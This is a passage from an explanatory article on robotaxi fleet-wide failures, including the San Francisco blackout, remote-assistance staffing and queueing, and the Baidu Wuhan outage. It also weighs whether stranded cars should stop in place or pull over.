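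Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) made this assumption explicit in *Beyond safety drivers*, when they calculated how many remote operators a national system would need. They modeled requests as a Poisson process, in which one request does not make another more likely, and called it "highly unlikely" that all vehicles would need help simultaneously. Allowing for highly clustered requests raised their estimate for New York by 18%, from 103 operators to 122, but a blackout can multiply requests several times over.

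In a hypothetical fleet of 600 cars, where each car needs a minute of remote help about once an hour, ten cars are getting help at any moment on average. If the cars need help independently of one another, 20 workers are enough 99.8% of the time.

Now a blackout makes each moving car request help every ten minutes. The 20 workers can answer 20 requests a minute, which is as many as 200 moving cars generate. The queue grows until the other 400 cars are standing still, and each stop lasts about 20 minutes. With 40 workers, about 200 cars would be standing still. The same would be true with 20 workers if each moving car requested help half as often. To avoid a lasting queue, the company would need at least 55 workers, nearly three times its normal staff.

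Stopped cars can add to delays by blocking one another. Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were doing this, so remote staff might have had to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car separately may answer requests in an order that doesn't free any of them. Smith also warns that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can make delays keep growing. The remote workers could not drive the cars out of the way because they only give advice. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a separate US-based team could move a stopped vehicle.

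The blackout was a common cause, like whatever froze two of the Lufthansa airliner's sensors within a minute. But the Waymo cars could cause a traffic jam without being faulty. They all ran similar software and met the same unusual situation, so a cautious response that was harmless in one car blocked traffic when many cars responded that way at once. Testing cars one at a time would not reveal this problem.

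### Waymo's changes

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. After the blackout, it added a system that alerts its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can now also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the city hearing, it reported more training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. In one case, city officials had waited almost an hour for a response.

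The alert is an assumption monitor for the whole fleet. It cannot prevent a surge, but it can prompt Waymo to act before the queue gets long. In December, Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after the surge began.

When the cars request help less often, people also check fewer of their decisions. The thousands of successful crossings support letting the cars decide without help at most dark signals. But police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the blackout, and the four-way-stop rule does not apply there. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 partly because the cars had trouble with intersections under manual control. A car that no longer requests help at a dark signal therefore has to recognize when an officer has taken over.

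Remote workers also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The report, based on answers from seven companies, found no federal standards for remote assistance. None of the companies would disclose how often its cars need help, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge in requests each could handle.

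The report covers transmission delays in more detail. They average 150 milliseconds for Waymo's domestic staff and 250 milliseconds for its staff abroad. These delays matter when traffic is moving fast. In the blackout, however, the stops Waymo reported lasted two minutes or more, at least 480 times the longer delay, so the shortage of available workers mattered far more than how far away they were.

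### Similar failures in 2026

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across Wuhan, China. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) cites reports of at least 100 affected cars. Some stopped in live lanes, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated ring road for much of a journey that took nearly two hours. Videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the robotaxis from behind, although police reported no injuries.

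Police blamed a "system failure". 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), written 100 days later, attributes the outage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped the cars where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, had also considered a communication failure the likely cause, and told Wang's publication that the cars should ideally have pulled over.

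If this account is right, the Wuhan fallback depended even more on other drivers than Waymo's did. Waymo's cars in San Francisco stopped at intersections, where drivers expect stationary vehicles. A car that stops on an elevated ring road relies on the drivers behind it to notice in time.

China responded by suspending new permits for highly automated vehicles (Alvarez, 2026, *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan*). By July, it was authorizing robotaxis again (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A national safety standard was already in preparation. The draft completed in June requires a car to respond reasonably using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. China has since issued the standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 (The Standard, *China issues mandatory safety requirements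 for autonomous vehicles*).

Other shared causes have stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco since the blackout. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July 2026. A car can't pull over once its battery is empty, so it has to leave traffic before then.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams on flooded streets on 18 November. This time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Storms can be forecast, unlike substation fires, and a smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but at least one car still blocked an intersection and another broke down.

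### Moving or staying put

Pulling over is an active fallback that needs working sensors, a free place to go and correct information about what has just happened. Stopping in place is passive and needs much less information, but it relies on drivers behind the car to brake and on someone to answer its request for help or come to collect it. It also works badly when many cars stop in the same streets.

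A car can choose between stopping in place and pulling out of the lane according to what triggered the fallback. After a collision, the car's information about what is around and beneath it may be wrong, so it should normally stay where it is. A lost connection or an unanswered request doesn't affect the cameras and lidar, so the car can often still get out of the lane safely. After Waymo suspended the service, it told its fleet to pull over and park, which suggests that at least some of the waiting cars could have done so earlier.

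One possible rule is that a car that gets no answer within, say, a minute would look for a place to pull over, unless it has just hit something. The time limit would have to depend on the road, since a minute is a long time to stand on an elevated highway. In gridlock there may be no free curb, and a hundred cars searching for one would add to the traffic.

The time limit does not help after a collision during a communications outage. The car should not move because someone may be underneath it, and remote staff cannot check. Koopman told Axios (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025) that the blackout was a preview of what would happen in an earthquake, which could cause many such collisions at once.
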